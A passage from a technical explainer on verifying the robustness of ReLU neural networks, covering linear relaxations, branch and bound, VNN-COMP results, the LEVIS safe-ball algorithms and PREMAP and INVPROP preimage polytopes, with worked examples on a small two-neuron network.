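The x2 terms cancel, so f is at least 2 − x1 − 2ε. The worst case is 2 − 3ε, which raises the provable radius to 2/3. In deeper networks, the verifier builds such lines for every neuron, layer by layer. Finding the worst case of a linear function over a box takes very little computation, because each coordinate is just set to the worse end of its range.

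The Lipschitz bound uses the steepness of f. If f can't change by more than K per unit of distance, the property holds within f(c)/K of the centre. In the example, moving every coordinate by at most ε can change f by at most 2ε, so K is 2 and the bound at the origin is 2/2 = 1, which happens to be exact. At (−1, 0) the bound is again 1, but the safe radius is 1.5. The bound is too small there because it is calculated as if f had its steepest slope all the way, when f is flat at first. The smallest valid K is also hard to compute for a large network. A common substitute is the product of one constant per layer, which here is 2 × 2 = 4 and gives a radius of only 0.5 at the origin.

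Randomized smoothing scales much further, but its guarantee is for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to the input many times and return the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one answer comes up with probability p above one half, this smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

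σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. At the origin of the example, noise with σ = 0.5 lands on a safe input about 97.5% of the time, which gives a radius of 0.98. In practice p comes from sampling. If 975 of 1,000 samples are safe, the radius that one can claim with 99.9% confidence is only about 0.85. It holds for the vote over noisy inputs, and a user who runs the original network without noise has no guarantee from it.

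### Branch and bound

To get from 2/3 to the exact radius of 1, a complete verifier divides the problem and computes new bounds for each part. At ε = 0.9 the linear bound on f is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, so the first attempt ends in "unknown". The verifier then splits on the first ReLU:

- Where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, this ReLU outputs exactly 0 and only the second one needs a line. The bound on f rises to 0.2, which proves this part.
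- Where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs exactly x1 + x2, but the bound is still −0.7. Splitting on the second ReLU as well makes f exactly 2 − 2·x1 in one part and 2 − x1 − x2 in the other. Both are at least 0.2.

Three subproblems therefore settle the query, and the same splits work for every ε below 1. Splitting on ReLUs must end because there are only finitely many of them. The verifier can also split the input region. Dividing the square along x2 = 0 and drawing new lines for each half raises the provable radius from 2/3 to 3/4, and further cuts bring it closer to 1. Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs.

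The number of subproblems can double with every round of splitting, so the quality of the bounds matters a great deal. Recomputing every bound after each split usually takes too much computation, so verifiers have tended to keep the initial bounds for the inner layers. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) improves these bounds with less computation. It uses the linear bounds that earlier verifiers discarded when they failed to prove a subproblem, because those bounds still limit where any adversarial example can be.

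At ε = 0.9 in the example, f is at least 0.2 − x1. Any failure must therefore have x1 ≥ 0.2, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the remaining region, the two sums range from −0.7 to 1.8 and the lines fit more tightly. The new bound is f ≥ 0.992 − 1.44·x1, so any failure must have x1 ≥ 0.689. One more round gives a lower bound of about 0.01 on f, which proves the query without splitting.

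Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because the remaining region is always a box. In a network with three inner layers, updating the neuron bounds over the smaller box took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds to recompute them fully. Their second method, complete clipping, applies the constraint to individual neurons without expanding the region to a box. With one constraint, the best bound for a neuron can be found by solving a problem in one variable. Their solver was about 880 times faster than a standard commercial one at similar accuracy.

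Clipping removed up to 96% of the subproblems on one benchmark, but it did not always reduce running time. In one case in Zhou and colleagues' slides, relaxed clipping cut the time from 1,581 to 1,194 seconds, while complete clipping raised it to 2,846. The extra precision of complete clipping helped on harder problems. It was the only method that finished on the larger of two drone controllers, taking 29 hours.

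### Boxes with unequal sides

A cube has to stop growing in every direction once it reaches a failure in any direction. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) instead gives each input feature its own half-width and maximizes the volume of the resulting box, subject to a proven bound on the network's output. These boxes were larger than the corresponding cubes, and their half-widths show which features the network is most sensitive to. Binary search alone can't find the largest box, because when two boxes have different proportions, neither may contain the other.

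The largest safe box centred at the origin in the example is the original square, with area 4, even if the half-width and half-height can differ. If the half-height is above 1, the half-width must shrink so that the two add up to at most 2. With asymmetric bounds, which set a separate limit in each direction, the box can extend left to the edge of the domain at x1 = −3 while keeping its other three sides, which doubles the area to 8.

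Maximizing area alone can leave the input unprotected in some directions. The largest safe box that includes the origin reaches from −3 to 0 in x1 and from −2 to 2 in x2. Its area is 12, but the origin is on its right-hand edge, so the box doesn't cover even the smallest increase in x1. Fixing a minimum half-width before enlarging the box ensures protection against small errors in every direction.

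Data can also determine the box's proportions. For a benchmark on sentence classifiers, researchers reworded each sentence without changing its meaning, converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Ladner and colleagues report that the property held on 418 of the 1,080 boxes and failed somewhere in the other 662.

### What complete verifiers can handle now

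*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN won. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and had just added clipping. For smaller networks, it also uses the MIP encoding, with neuron bounds from its linear relaxation.

It won again in 2026 against twelve other tools, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. An intentionally minimal entry, which runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching, settled 1,551, so these simple methods were enough for nearly half of the queries.

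The 2026 results for α,β-CROWN show what makes a query hard:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
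| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but some of them allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain operations that are more difficult to bound than a ReLU. ACT received credit for all 200 transformer queries. That result deserves some caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and a false certificate is hard to detect here because the designers had removed images on which an attack succeeded. For the traffic-sign networks, which round their weights to +1 or −1, the tools settled 36 queries, all by finding violations.

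Training also affects how many queries can be settled. Among the six classifiers trained for provable robustness, a wide network trained for changes of 2/255 had 14% of its queries still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255 had only 1.3% unsettled, although the ball's radius was four times as large.

These scores are for one fixed radius per query, and finding the safe radius is harder. The binary search approaches the radius where the worst value of f is 0, and near that radius even a slightly loose bound fails. In the example, a single linear relaxation is enough to decide ε = 0.6, but ε = 0.9 already needs splitting or clipping. Finding the exact radius is a reasonable goal for a network with five inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, but for most image classifiers the search will run out of time before L and U meet.

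## Moving the centre and joining balls: the LEVIS method

The size of a safe ball depends on its centre, and the input a user starts from may lie near one edge of a much larger safe region. In the example network, the largest safe circle around the origin has a radius of 1 and covers only 16% of the safe region. The property fails just to the right of the circle, at x1 = 1, but the safe region extends left to the edge of the domain.

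Chehade and colleagues present two algorithms. LEVIS-α moves the centre of a ball until the ball fits between opposite boundaries of the region. LEVIS-β keeps every ball it finds and joins them.

### LEVIS-α: moving the centre

For a network with d inputs, one pass of LEVIS-α starts from a centre c and works as follows:

1. Find the adversarial example b1 nearest to c, using the MIP from the previous section. Its distance from c is the radius of the ball.
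2. Find the nearest adversarial example b2 on the opposite side of c, along the same line.
3. Find the nearest adversarial example in a direction perpendicular to that line, and then the one opposite it. Continue until there are d pairs.
4. Move c to the average of all 2d points.

The algorithm repeats this until the radius changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

Restricting the search to a direction adds little difficulty. A point x lies opposite b1 if x − c = k·(b1 − c) for some negative number k, and it lies in a perpendicular direction if (x − c)·(b1 − c) = 0. Since c and b1 are already known, both conditions are linear, so the problem is still a MIP. (The pseudocode in the conference paper has an angle of 90° in step 2, but the text and the 2024 preprint make it clear that b2 should lie opposite b1.)

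On the example network, start at the origin and measure distance with the Euclidean norm. The nearest failure is at (1, 0). In the opposite direction f stays at 2, so a search for failures would find nothing, and the edge of the domain has to count as a boundary. That gives the point (−3, 0). The perpendicular pair is (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the average of the four points is (−0.5, 0). Further passes go like this:

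| Centre | Radius | Pair along the x1 axis | Perpendicular pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) and (−3, 0) | (0, 2) and (0, −2) |
| (−0.5, 0) | 1.5 | (1, 0) and (−3, 0) | (−0.5, 2.5) and (−0.5, −2.5) |
| (−0.75, 0) | 1.75 | (1, 0) and (−3, 0) | (−0.75, 2.75) and (−0.75, −2.75) |
| (−0.875, 0) | 1.875 | (1, 0) and (−3, 0) | (−0.875, 2.875) and (−0.875, −2.875) |

Each pass halves the remaining distance to (−1, 0), and the radius approaches 2. No safe circle can be larger, because it must fit between x1 = −3 and x1 = 1. The final circle covers 63% of the safe region, about four times as much as the circle around the origin.

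In the maximum norm, the path depends on which point the solver returns, because every point on the hexagon's right-hand edge is equally close to the origin. If the solver returns (1, 0), the squares approach the largest safe square, which has half-width 5/3 and centre (−4/3, 0).

The origin is still only 1 away from a failure, even though it now lies inside a circle of radius 2. LEVIS-α is therefore of no use for finding how much noise a particular input can tolerate. It suits a user who wants a large operating region and has some freedom to choose where it is.

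With three or more inputs, step 3 can repeat directions because, in the preprint, each new direction has to be perpendicular only to the one before it. The third pair must be perpendicular to the second, but b1, the nearest adversarial example of all, already satisfies that condition. The solver can return b1 again, and the search would then alternate between the same two lines and ignore every other direction. Making each direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones solves this and adds only a few linear constraints.

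### Where averaging goes wrong

The main text of the conference paper states that, for any bounded safe region, LEVIS-α converges to a ball that touches the boundary in at least two places, but the proof in the appendix covers only convex regions. In a note after the proof, Chehade and colleagues concede that the centre can jump back and forth forever in a region with two wide parts and a bottleneck between them. They conjecture that this is rare and report that the algorithm tends to get "caught" in small convex parts of the region. That avoids the jumping, but a small part of the region can only hold a small ball.

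A more basic problem is that the new centre can fall outside a region that bends. Take an L-shaped region whose two arms are each 1 wide and 10 long, with the outer corner at the origin. Starting from (0.4, 0.5), the four boundary points are (0, 0.5), (10, 0.5), (0.4, 0) and (0.4, 10). Their average, (2.7, 2.75), is outside the region, so the new centre is itself an adversarial example and its safe radius is 0. This can't happen in a convex region, because the average of boundary points always lies inside. In general, the user should run the network on each new centre before going on.

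The proof for convex regions also has a gap. It measures how unbalanced the centre is by comparing the distances to the boundary in opposite directions, and relies on the claim that every pass reduces this imbalance by at least a fixed positive multiple of the radius. In the example network, the imbalance along the x1 axis goes from 2 to 1, 0.5 and then 0.25. The reductions shrink towards 0 while the radius grows, so no such multiple exists.

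Even if the ball ends up touching the boundary twice, it may not be the largest that fits. For example, the region could be a strip that widens from left to right, with x1 from 0 to 10 and |x2| at most 1 + 0.1·x1. The largest circle that fits is near the wide end, centred at about (8.19, 0) with a radius of about 1.81. LEVIS-α ends up near (5, 0) with a radius of about 1.49, so its circle has two thirds of the largest circle's area. The points on the two end walls move the average towards the middle of the strip, even though those walls are too far away to limit the ball there.

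The radius can shrink even from a good starting point. From (8.2, 0), where the radius is 1.80, the next centre is (6.6, 0) and the radius drops to 1.65. An implementation should keep the largest ball found. It should also measure the radius again at the end, because the preprint's pseudocode returns the last centre with the radius measured at the previous one.

The strip is convex, but the centre ends up alternating between two points about 0.01 apart, just above and just below the middle line. At each point the circle touches one sloping side and misses the other by 0.01. So the theorem fails even for convex regions, although by an amount that hardly matters in practice. The algorithm still stops, because the radius is the same at both points.

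The balls are still safe wherever their centres are, because each one comes from an exact search for the nearest failure. The theorem would have added some assurance about their size.

### LEVIS-β: joining balls

A single ball fits poorly in a long or irregular region. LEVIS-β starts with the safe ball around the given input, then places a new centre just inside its surface. The new centre is safe because it lies inside a verified ball. The algorithm searches for the nearest adversarial example to find the new radius, adds the new ball to its collection, and repeats. It stops when the balls are smaller than a set size. Every point in the union of the balls is safe because it lies in at least one verified ball.

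How much a new ball adds depends on which way the centre moves. In the example, the first circle has radius 1 and an area of 3.14. A new centre at (0, 0.99) has a safe radius of only 0.71, because the sloping edge is close, and the new circle adds about 0.9 to the area. A new centre at (−0.99, 0) has a safe radius of 1.99, and its circle contains the whole first circle and has an area of 12.4.

A network with many inputs has too many directions to try them all. A cube in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and Chehade and colleagues point out that checking only the corners might miss the nearest failure, which can lie anywhere on the cube's surface. In the preprint, they instead look for adversarial examples in perpendicular directions, as in LEVIS-α, and centre the next ball between the surface of the last ball and the adversarial example. This centre is also safe, since there is no closer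 failure along that line. If it already lies in the union, the algorithm moves it halfway towards the adversarial example and checks again.

The preprint's text requires a new search at every new centre, but its pseudocode instead sets the radius to the distance from the new centre to the adversarial example found by the previous search. On the example network, this radius is too large at the first move. From the origin, the perpendicular search finds (0, 2), and the new centre is (0, 1.5), so the pseudocode gives a radius of 0.5. The true safe radius there is about 0.35. The circle of radius 0.5 includes the point (0.3, 1.8), where f is −0.1. A perpendicular search finds the nearest failure along one set of directions from the old centre, which may not be the nearest failure to the new centre.

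A union of balls also covers corners and edges poorly when they don't match the shape of the ball. No number of circles can completely fill a corner of the hexagon. Squares fill the two corners on the left exactly, but they leave small triangles along the sloping edges, and filling these takes ever smaller squares. A long run of LEVIS-β therefore tends to produce many tiny balls near the boundary.

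### A faster solver

Both algorithms need many solves. One pass of LEVIS-α takes 2d of them, which is 6 for the power-flow network and 1,568 for an MNIST network with one input per pixel. The conference version avoids most of the binary variables to make each solve faster.

One can describe a ReLU with input z and output y without any binary variable. Let s = y − z. Then y = max(0, z) exactly when

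y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and y·s = 0.

If s is 0, the ReLU is on and y equals z. If y is 0, the ReLU is off and s equals −z. The requirement that at least one of the non-negative numbers y and s be 0 is called a complementarity constraint. A solver for smooth nonlinear problems can handle it by first allowing y·s to be slightly above 0, then reducing that allowance step by step.

Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021), in *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, compared the two encodings on almost the same problem. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they looked for the nearest image that a network would classify as a 0 by a clear margin, with a limit of one hour per search. With one layer of 40 ReLUs, the MIP took 77 seconds on average and the complementarity version took 1.5 seconds. With two layers of 100 ReLUs, the MIP solver finished no searches, while the complementarity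 version took 57 seconds on average.

The drawback of the complementarity version is that its solver searches locally from its starting point and may stop at a local optimum. On the three networks where the MIP solved all 100 cases, the complementarity version's average distances were 0.6% to 1.7% too long. Even a small overestimate is a problem for verification, because the ball then contains the true nearest failure.

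*LEVIS* follows the complementarity solve with a small MIP. *On Optimal Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems using Complementarity Constraints* (Kazi, Wang and Biegler, 2025) explains a strategy of this kind in detail. After the first solve, most neurons are clearly on or off. A neuron is undecided if its input is exactly 0, so that y and s are both 0. The small MIP has binary variables only for the undecided neurons and is used to search for a small move that would improve the solution. If there is one, the solver restarts with those neurons fixed on or off to match the move. If there is none, or if no neuron was undecided, the procedure stops.

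Kazi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which two non-negative variables can't both be above 0 and the best answer is (1, 0). One commercial solver, when started exactly at (0, 0), reported that point as optimal. Because both variables are 0 there, the small MIP can test increasing either one. It showed that increasing the first variable helps, and the next solve reached (1, 0).

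The strategy guarantees only that no small move improves the answer. There may still be a better solution further away, as in the example network. From the centre (−1, 0), the nearest failure is (1, 0), at a distance of 2. But (0.5, 1.5), on the upper sloping edge, is also a local optimum, at a distance of 2.12. One ReLU is clearly on there and the other clearly off, so no neuron is undecided and the small MIP never runs. A solver that reached this point would report a radius of 2.12, although the circle with that radius contains (1.1, 0), where f is −0.2.

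For the image networks, Chehade and colleagues report that the combined solver took 1.34 seconds on MNIST, against 10.48 for the full MIP, a speed-up of 7.8 times. On CIFAR-10 it took 5.96 seconds against 17.47, a speed-up of 2.9 times. Chehade and colleagues claim a six-fold reduction in the paper's abstract and up to 17-fold in the conference proceedings abstract, but neither figure matches these timings.

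The networks are also small. The paper lists 894 neurons for the MNIST network, which matches 784 inputs, 100 ReLUs and 10 outputs. Even the full MIP therefore needs at most 100 binary variables. If each directional search takes as long as the reported solves, one pass of LEVIS-α on this network would take about 35 minutes with the fast solver and four and a half hours with the full MIP.

### Results on the power-flow network

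The most informative results are for the power-flow network, which has three inputs and must keep three generators within their limits. Chehade and colleagues measured the radius of the safe ball around the nominal demands in the maximum norm, the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean distance). They compared each radius with a lower bound derived from a Lipschitz constant. The volumes below are calculated from the exact radii.

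| Norm | Shape | Exact radius (MW) | Lipschitz bound (MW) | Ratio | Volume of the exact ball (MW³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | cube | 16.24 | 4.52 | 3.6 | 34,300 |
| ℓ1 | octahedron | 47.28 | 4.80 | 9.9 | 140,900 |
| ℓ2 | sphere | 28.12 | 12.88 | 2.2 | 93,100 |

The weakness of the local solver does not affect the exact radii, because they also appear in the preprint, which used the full MIP. They show that an exact search can be worth the effort when there are few inputs. But the Lipschitz bound is a weak baseline. It multiplies one constant per layer, which was too pessimistic by a factor of 2 even on the two-neuron example. A linear relaxation like those in most verifiers would have been a more useful comparison.

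The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In the preprint, the same Lipschitz bounds were larger by a factor of √2, at 6.39, 6.79 and 18.22, so the ratios were only 2.5, 7.0 and 1.5. A factor of √2 makes sense when the property compares two class scores in the Euclidean norm, because both scores can change at once. Here each margin compares one generator's output with a fixed limit, so the preprint's larger bounds may well be right.

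On this network, the published radius is largest for ℓ1 and smallest for the maximum norm, although the preprint remarks the opposite. The ℓ1 octahedron also has about four times the volume of the maximum-norm cube. The nearest failure in the maximum norm changes no demand by more than 16.24 MW, yet its Euclidean distance from the centre must be at least 28.12 MW. That is possible only if all three demands change by about 16.2 MW at once, so the failure lies almost exactly at a corner of the cube. A cube reaches furthest at its corners, so it has to stop growing early, while an octahedron has flat faces in those directions and can grow larger.

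In the example network, the nearest failure to the origin lies along one axis, so the radius is 1 in all three norms, and the square has the largest area. No norm is best in general, but trying all three takes only three solves.

Chehade and colleagues ran LEVIS-α, which lets the centre move, five times in each norm. The radius levelled off at 3 to 9 times the radii from the two fixed-centre methods. Tripling the radius multiplies the volume by 27, but the cube around the nominal demands already reached beyond the training data, so much of the extra volume may be of little practical use.

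LEVIS-β, run in the maximum norm, produced 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 MW. The largest has about three times the volume of the cube around the nominal demands, so searching outwards found a better centre here too. The median radius is only 0.42 MW. 39 of the 52 balls have a radius of 2.46 MW or less, and together they have at most 4.5% of the volume of the largest. The small balls are mostly far from the starting point, probably in tight spaces near the boundary, as expected from the geometry of corners.

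These statistics are the same in the preprint and the conference paper. If they came from the preprint's pseudocode rather than the procedure in its text, some of the 52 balls could contain failures. Running a forward verifier on each ball would show whether any do, and this would be quick because the network has only three inputs.

### Results on images, and what is missing

On MNIST, Chehade and colleagues started from the first image in the test set, the "7" with an adversarial example 0.1 away. Most of the balls that LEVIS-β found had radii below 0.07. The researchers had reduced each image to 50 numbers before training, and with 50 inputs, a ball with 70% of another's radius has about one 55-millionth of its volume. With the original 784 inputs, the fraction would be about 10⁻¹²¹. Joining smaller balls to a larger one therefore adds practically no volume. It may still extend the verified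 region in a useful direction, but showing that would require testing whether real variations of the digit fall inside the new balls.

*LEVIS* is meant to capture the whole safe region, so the natural measure of success would be the coverage ratio, the share of that region's volume that the balls fill. Chehade and colleagues do not report one, even for the power-flow network. Based on the published statistics, the union of the balls could be anywhere from about 105,000 MW³, the volume of the largest ball, to about 580,000 MW³, the most that the mean and variance of the radii would allow if no two balls overlapped. The volume of the safe region is also unknown, and it depends on the bounds set on each demand.

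They also don't compare any models, although they propose the method for model selection. The weakness of LEVIS-α in the widening strip could matter more when comparing networks than it does for a single network. If two networks have safe regions of different shapes, the averaging may find nearly the largest ball in one and a ball much smaller than the largest in the other. The ranking would then depend partly on how well the search worked in each region.

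## Covering the region with polytopes

LEVIS-β has to fill corners and slanted edges with ever smaller balls. The safe region of a ReLU network has flat sides, so flat-sided pieces fit it much better. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 2. A polytope is a bounded set formed by intersecting finitely many half-spaces. Polygons without dents are polytopes in two dimensions, and cubes are polytopes in three.

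The network is linear for any fixed on/off pattern of its neurons, so the conditions "this neuron is on", "that neuron is off" and "f is above 0" are all linear inequalities. Inside a box-shaped domain, the inputs that satisfy them form a polytope, excluding any faces where f is exactly 0. The safe region is the union of these polytopes, with at most one for each on/off pattern.

The example network has four patterns, and each one contributes a piece:

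- With both neurons off, the whole left wedge is safe, with area 9.
- With only the neuron on x1 + x2 switched on, the piece has corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (−3, 3), and its area is 5.
- With only the neuron on x1 − x2 switched on, the piece is the mirror image, also with area 5.
- With both neurons on, the piece is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with area 1.

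The areas add up to 20, so four polytopes describe the hexagon exactly.

### Why exact enumeration breaks down

Matoba and Fleuret (2020), in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compute all the pieces by working backwards from the output. They start with a polytope of acceptable outputs and find its preimage one layer at a time. This is easy for a linear layer, because substituting the layer's formula into each inequality gives a single polytope. A layer of n ReLUs can turn one polytope into as many as 2ⁿ, one for each on/off pattern, and they must then trace each of these back through the earlier layers.

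An exact answer is attractive when errors build up over time, as when predicting where an aircraft could end up after many decisions. The usual alternative is to divide the inputs into small cells and treat any cell on a decision boundary as if the network could give several answers there. Matoba and Fleuret divided three inputs into 200 steps each, for 8 million cells. In 1% of these cells, the network still gave different answers at different corners.

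Zhang and colleagues ran the exact method as a baseline for PREMAP. It took 3,175 seconds on average for a network with 20 hidden neurons, and 6,363 seconds for networks with 21. The extra neuron doubled the time, and in both cases it took about 3 milliseconds per on/off pattern, so the program apparently checks every pattern. At that rate, 30 neurons would take 38 days and 40 would take about a century.

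Most of those patterns never occur. The 20-neuron network has about a million possible patterns, but its two inputs form a plane, which 20 lines cut into at most 211 pieces. A program can avoid most of the work by stepping from each piece to its neighbours, as GeoCert does. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) applies this idea to the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. For two of the properties tested, checking the first piece was enough to identify the networks that violate them. For a third, identifying most of the violating networks took 10,000 pieces. The search can stop at the first violation, but describing the whole safe region requires visiting every piece.

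### Half-spaces from linear bounds

PREMAP avoids enumeration by covering only part of the region. It starts from the linear relaxation that verifiers use, which gives a linear function g that is never above f in the domain. A verifier computes the minimum of g and can't prove the property from this bound if the minimum is negative. PREMAP keeps all the points where g is at least 0. Since f is at least g, the property holds at all of these points, except possibly where f and g are both 0. For a classifier, PREMAP computes one such bound for each rival class and intersects the resulting half-spaces.

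The first attempt often yields nothing. Over the whole domain of the example network, both neuron inputs range from −6 to 6, and the bound is g = −4 − x1. This is at least 0 only where x1 ≤ −4, which is outside the domain. PREMAP therefore divides the domain into parts and computes a new bound for each. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose the part with the largest missing volume, meaning safe volume that its polytope does not yet cover.
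2. Split that part in two.
3. Compute a new polytope for each half and adjust its bounds to enlarge it.
4. Stop if the polytopes together cover a target share of the safe region, such as 90%.

PREMAP estimates the volumes from random samples. Errors in these estimates can direct the search to the wrong part of the input region or stop it too early, but they cannot make a polytope unsafe, because safety depends only on the bounds.

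A split can cut the range of one input in half or separate the points where one neuron is on from those where it is off. On the example network, the options give very different results:

| Split | Parts | Area proved safe | Share of the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| x1 at 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| x2 at 0 | 2 | 3 | 15% |
| Both inputs at 0 | 4 | 14.3 | 72% |
| One neuron | 2 | 5.3 | 27% |
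| Both neurons | 4 | 20 | 100% |

Verifiers commonly cut the widest input range in half, but here the ranges are equal and only one of the two cuts helps at first. PREMAP tries a cut along every input and keeps the best. In early rounds, every cut may leave the polytopes empty, so volume alone can't rank them. PREMAP also gives partial credit for sample points that nearly satisfy the bounds. On three control networks, this scoring used 44% fewer polytopes on average and 51% less time than scoring by volume alone.

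Trying a split on every input is impractical for an image with hundreds of pixels, so PREMAP splits on neurons instead. It picks a neuron that is on for about half of the sample points, which keeps the two parts similar in size.

The lower line for a ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. PREMAP adjusts the slopes to increase the polytope's volume, while a verifier would adjust them to raise the lowest value of the bound. The under-approximation in the example uses only upper lines, which are fixed, but PREMAP can also produce over-approximations, which depend on the slopes. With both slopes at 0, PREMAP can't rule out any inputs. With both at 1/2, it can rule out x1 > 2, and with both at 1, it can rule out x1 > 1, which leaves the over-approximation of area 24 from the first section.

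When a region is split by whether a neuron is on or off, the boundary is flat for a neuron in the first layer. In later layers it is usually bent, so adding the on/off condition directly would produce a piece that is not a polytope. PREMAP replaces the condition with linear bounds on the neuron's input. One polytope covers points where the neuron is provably on, another covers points where it is provably off, and some points in between may be left out.

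Zhang and colleagues correctly add that any plane between those two bounds would also separate the pieces. But such a plane would leave some points on the wrong side of the real boundary, where the bound was never proved, so an implementation that used one could include unsafe inputs.

### Results with few inputs

The simplest test is a parking task in which a network classifies a position on a square into one of four parking lots, each filling a quarter of the square. The true region for each lot is also a square, but the exact method needed 7 to 20 polytopes to cover it because it splits the region along every neuron's line that crosses it. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the region on average with 4 polytopes, compared with 13 for the exact method, and took 1.1 seconds instead of 3,175.

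The nine networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft gave a similar result. PREMAP covered 91% of the region with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds on average, while the exact method needed 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds. An earlier version, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), reports a 564-fold speed-up on these networks. These speed-ups mostly reflect how wasteful it is to check a million or more patterns. The smaller number of polytopes is more useful, because anyone who plans or computes with the region has to handle each one.

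The three control networks are too large for the exact method. With a target of 75% coverage, PREMAP needed 66 polytopes and 31 seconds for a network that balances a pole on a cart. For a larger network that steers an aircraft, it needed 211 polytopes and about three minutes. Tripling the range of one of the larger network's inputs roughly tripled both the number of polytopes and the time. The number of polytopes for this network also rose sharply as the target approached 100%, as one would expect near a boundary with many small facets, so a target of 75% or 90% is a sensible compromise.

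Neuron splits were much less efficient than input splits on these tasks, although the example network shows the opposite. The pole-balancing network needed only 3 pieces with input splits, but 106 with neuron splits. An input split can fix many neurons at once, while a neuron split is only sure to fix one, which matters little in a network with two neurons but a lot in one with hundreds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with the verifier α,β-CROWN on a set of states for the pole-balancing network. The verifier returned "no" after 6.9 seconds. PREMAP took 3.6 seconds and returned two polytopes that cover 95% of the safe states.

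### Enclosing the failures instead

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method for enclosing a preimage in a polytope. INVPROP computes a provable limit on how far the preimage can extend in a chosen direction, which gives a half-space that contains the whole preimage. Intersecting the half-spaces from several directions gives the polytope. A polytope that encloses the safe region may also contain unsafe inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that any input is safe.

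A polytope that encloses the preimage is useful here when the preimage is the set of failures, where f ≤ 0. If the polytope contains every failure in the domain, every input in the domain outside it is safe. For a classifier, one can enclose the failures for each rival class in a separate polytope and keep the inputs outside all of them. Zhang and colleagues adapted INVPROP in this way for their comparison.

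The weakness of using a single polytope is that it can't follow a dent in the set of failures. In the example network, the failures form a C-shape around the right-hand end of the hexagon. The smallest polytope that contains them is the rectangle with x1 ≥ −1, so only the area to its left, 12 out of 20, is identified as safe. Even perfect bounds can't improve on this without splitting the domain. Splitting it at x2 = 0 and enclosing the failures in each half separately raises the limit to 18.

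Kotha and colleagues saw the same effect with a network trained to flag unfamiliar inputs. They enclosed the set of inputs that the network accepts as familiar in a polytope bounded in 40 directions. Without splitting the domain, a mixed-integer solver took 26 minutes and returned a polytope with 1.47 times the volume of the true set. INVPROP, which computes looser bounds, took 4 seconds and returned one with 4.39 times the volume. When they divided the domain into four, INVPROP took 12 seconds and the ratio dropped to 1.14, so splitting helped more than exact optimization did.

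INVPROP's main contribution is how it bounds the neurons. A forward verifier derives each neuron's range from the allowed inputs, and these ranges are very loose when the whole domain is allowed. INVPROP can also use the output condition, because it only has to describe inputs whose outputs meet that condition. In the upper half of the example's domain, x1 + x2 is at least −3. The first linear bound shows that every failure there has x1 + x2/3 ≥ −2, so x1 + x2 is at least −2 for failures. Recomputing the bound with this tighter range increases the area proved safe in that half from 1.5 to 3.1. Further rounds can improve the bound again. The clipping method in Clip-and-Verify also uses the assumption that a failure exists to narrow the search.

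Kotha and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to refine every layer this way grows with the square of the network's depth, and that shapes other than boxes become difficult in many dimensions. On the parking task, the adapted INVPROP covered 91% of the safe region in 2.4 seconds, close to PREMAP's result. A newer version did worse on the control networks. For the aircraft-steering network, it covered 44% after six minutes, while PREMAP covered 77% in 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's advantage to how it chooses where to split, and suggest combining it with INVPROP's tighter neuron bounds.

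### Images and patches

For images, Zhang and colleagues don't search the whole space of pictures. The domain is a small set around one image, which the user still has to choose. In the first test, every pixel of an MNIST digit could change by up to a fixed amount, and the network had six layers of 100 neurons. The target was again 75% coverage:

| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Coverage | Time (seconds) |
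|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 |

The largest of these domains has about 10¹³⁸ times the volume of the smallest, but needed only about 280 times as many polytopes. The difficulty depends much more on how many neurons can switch within the domain than on its volume.

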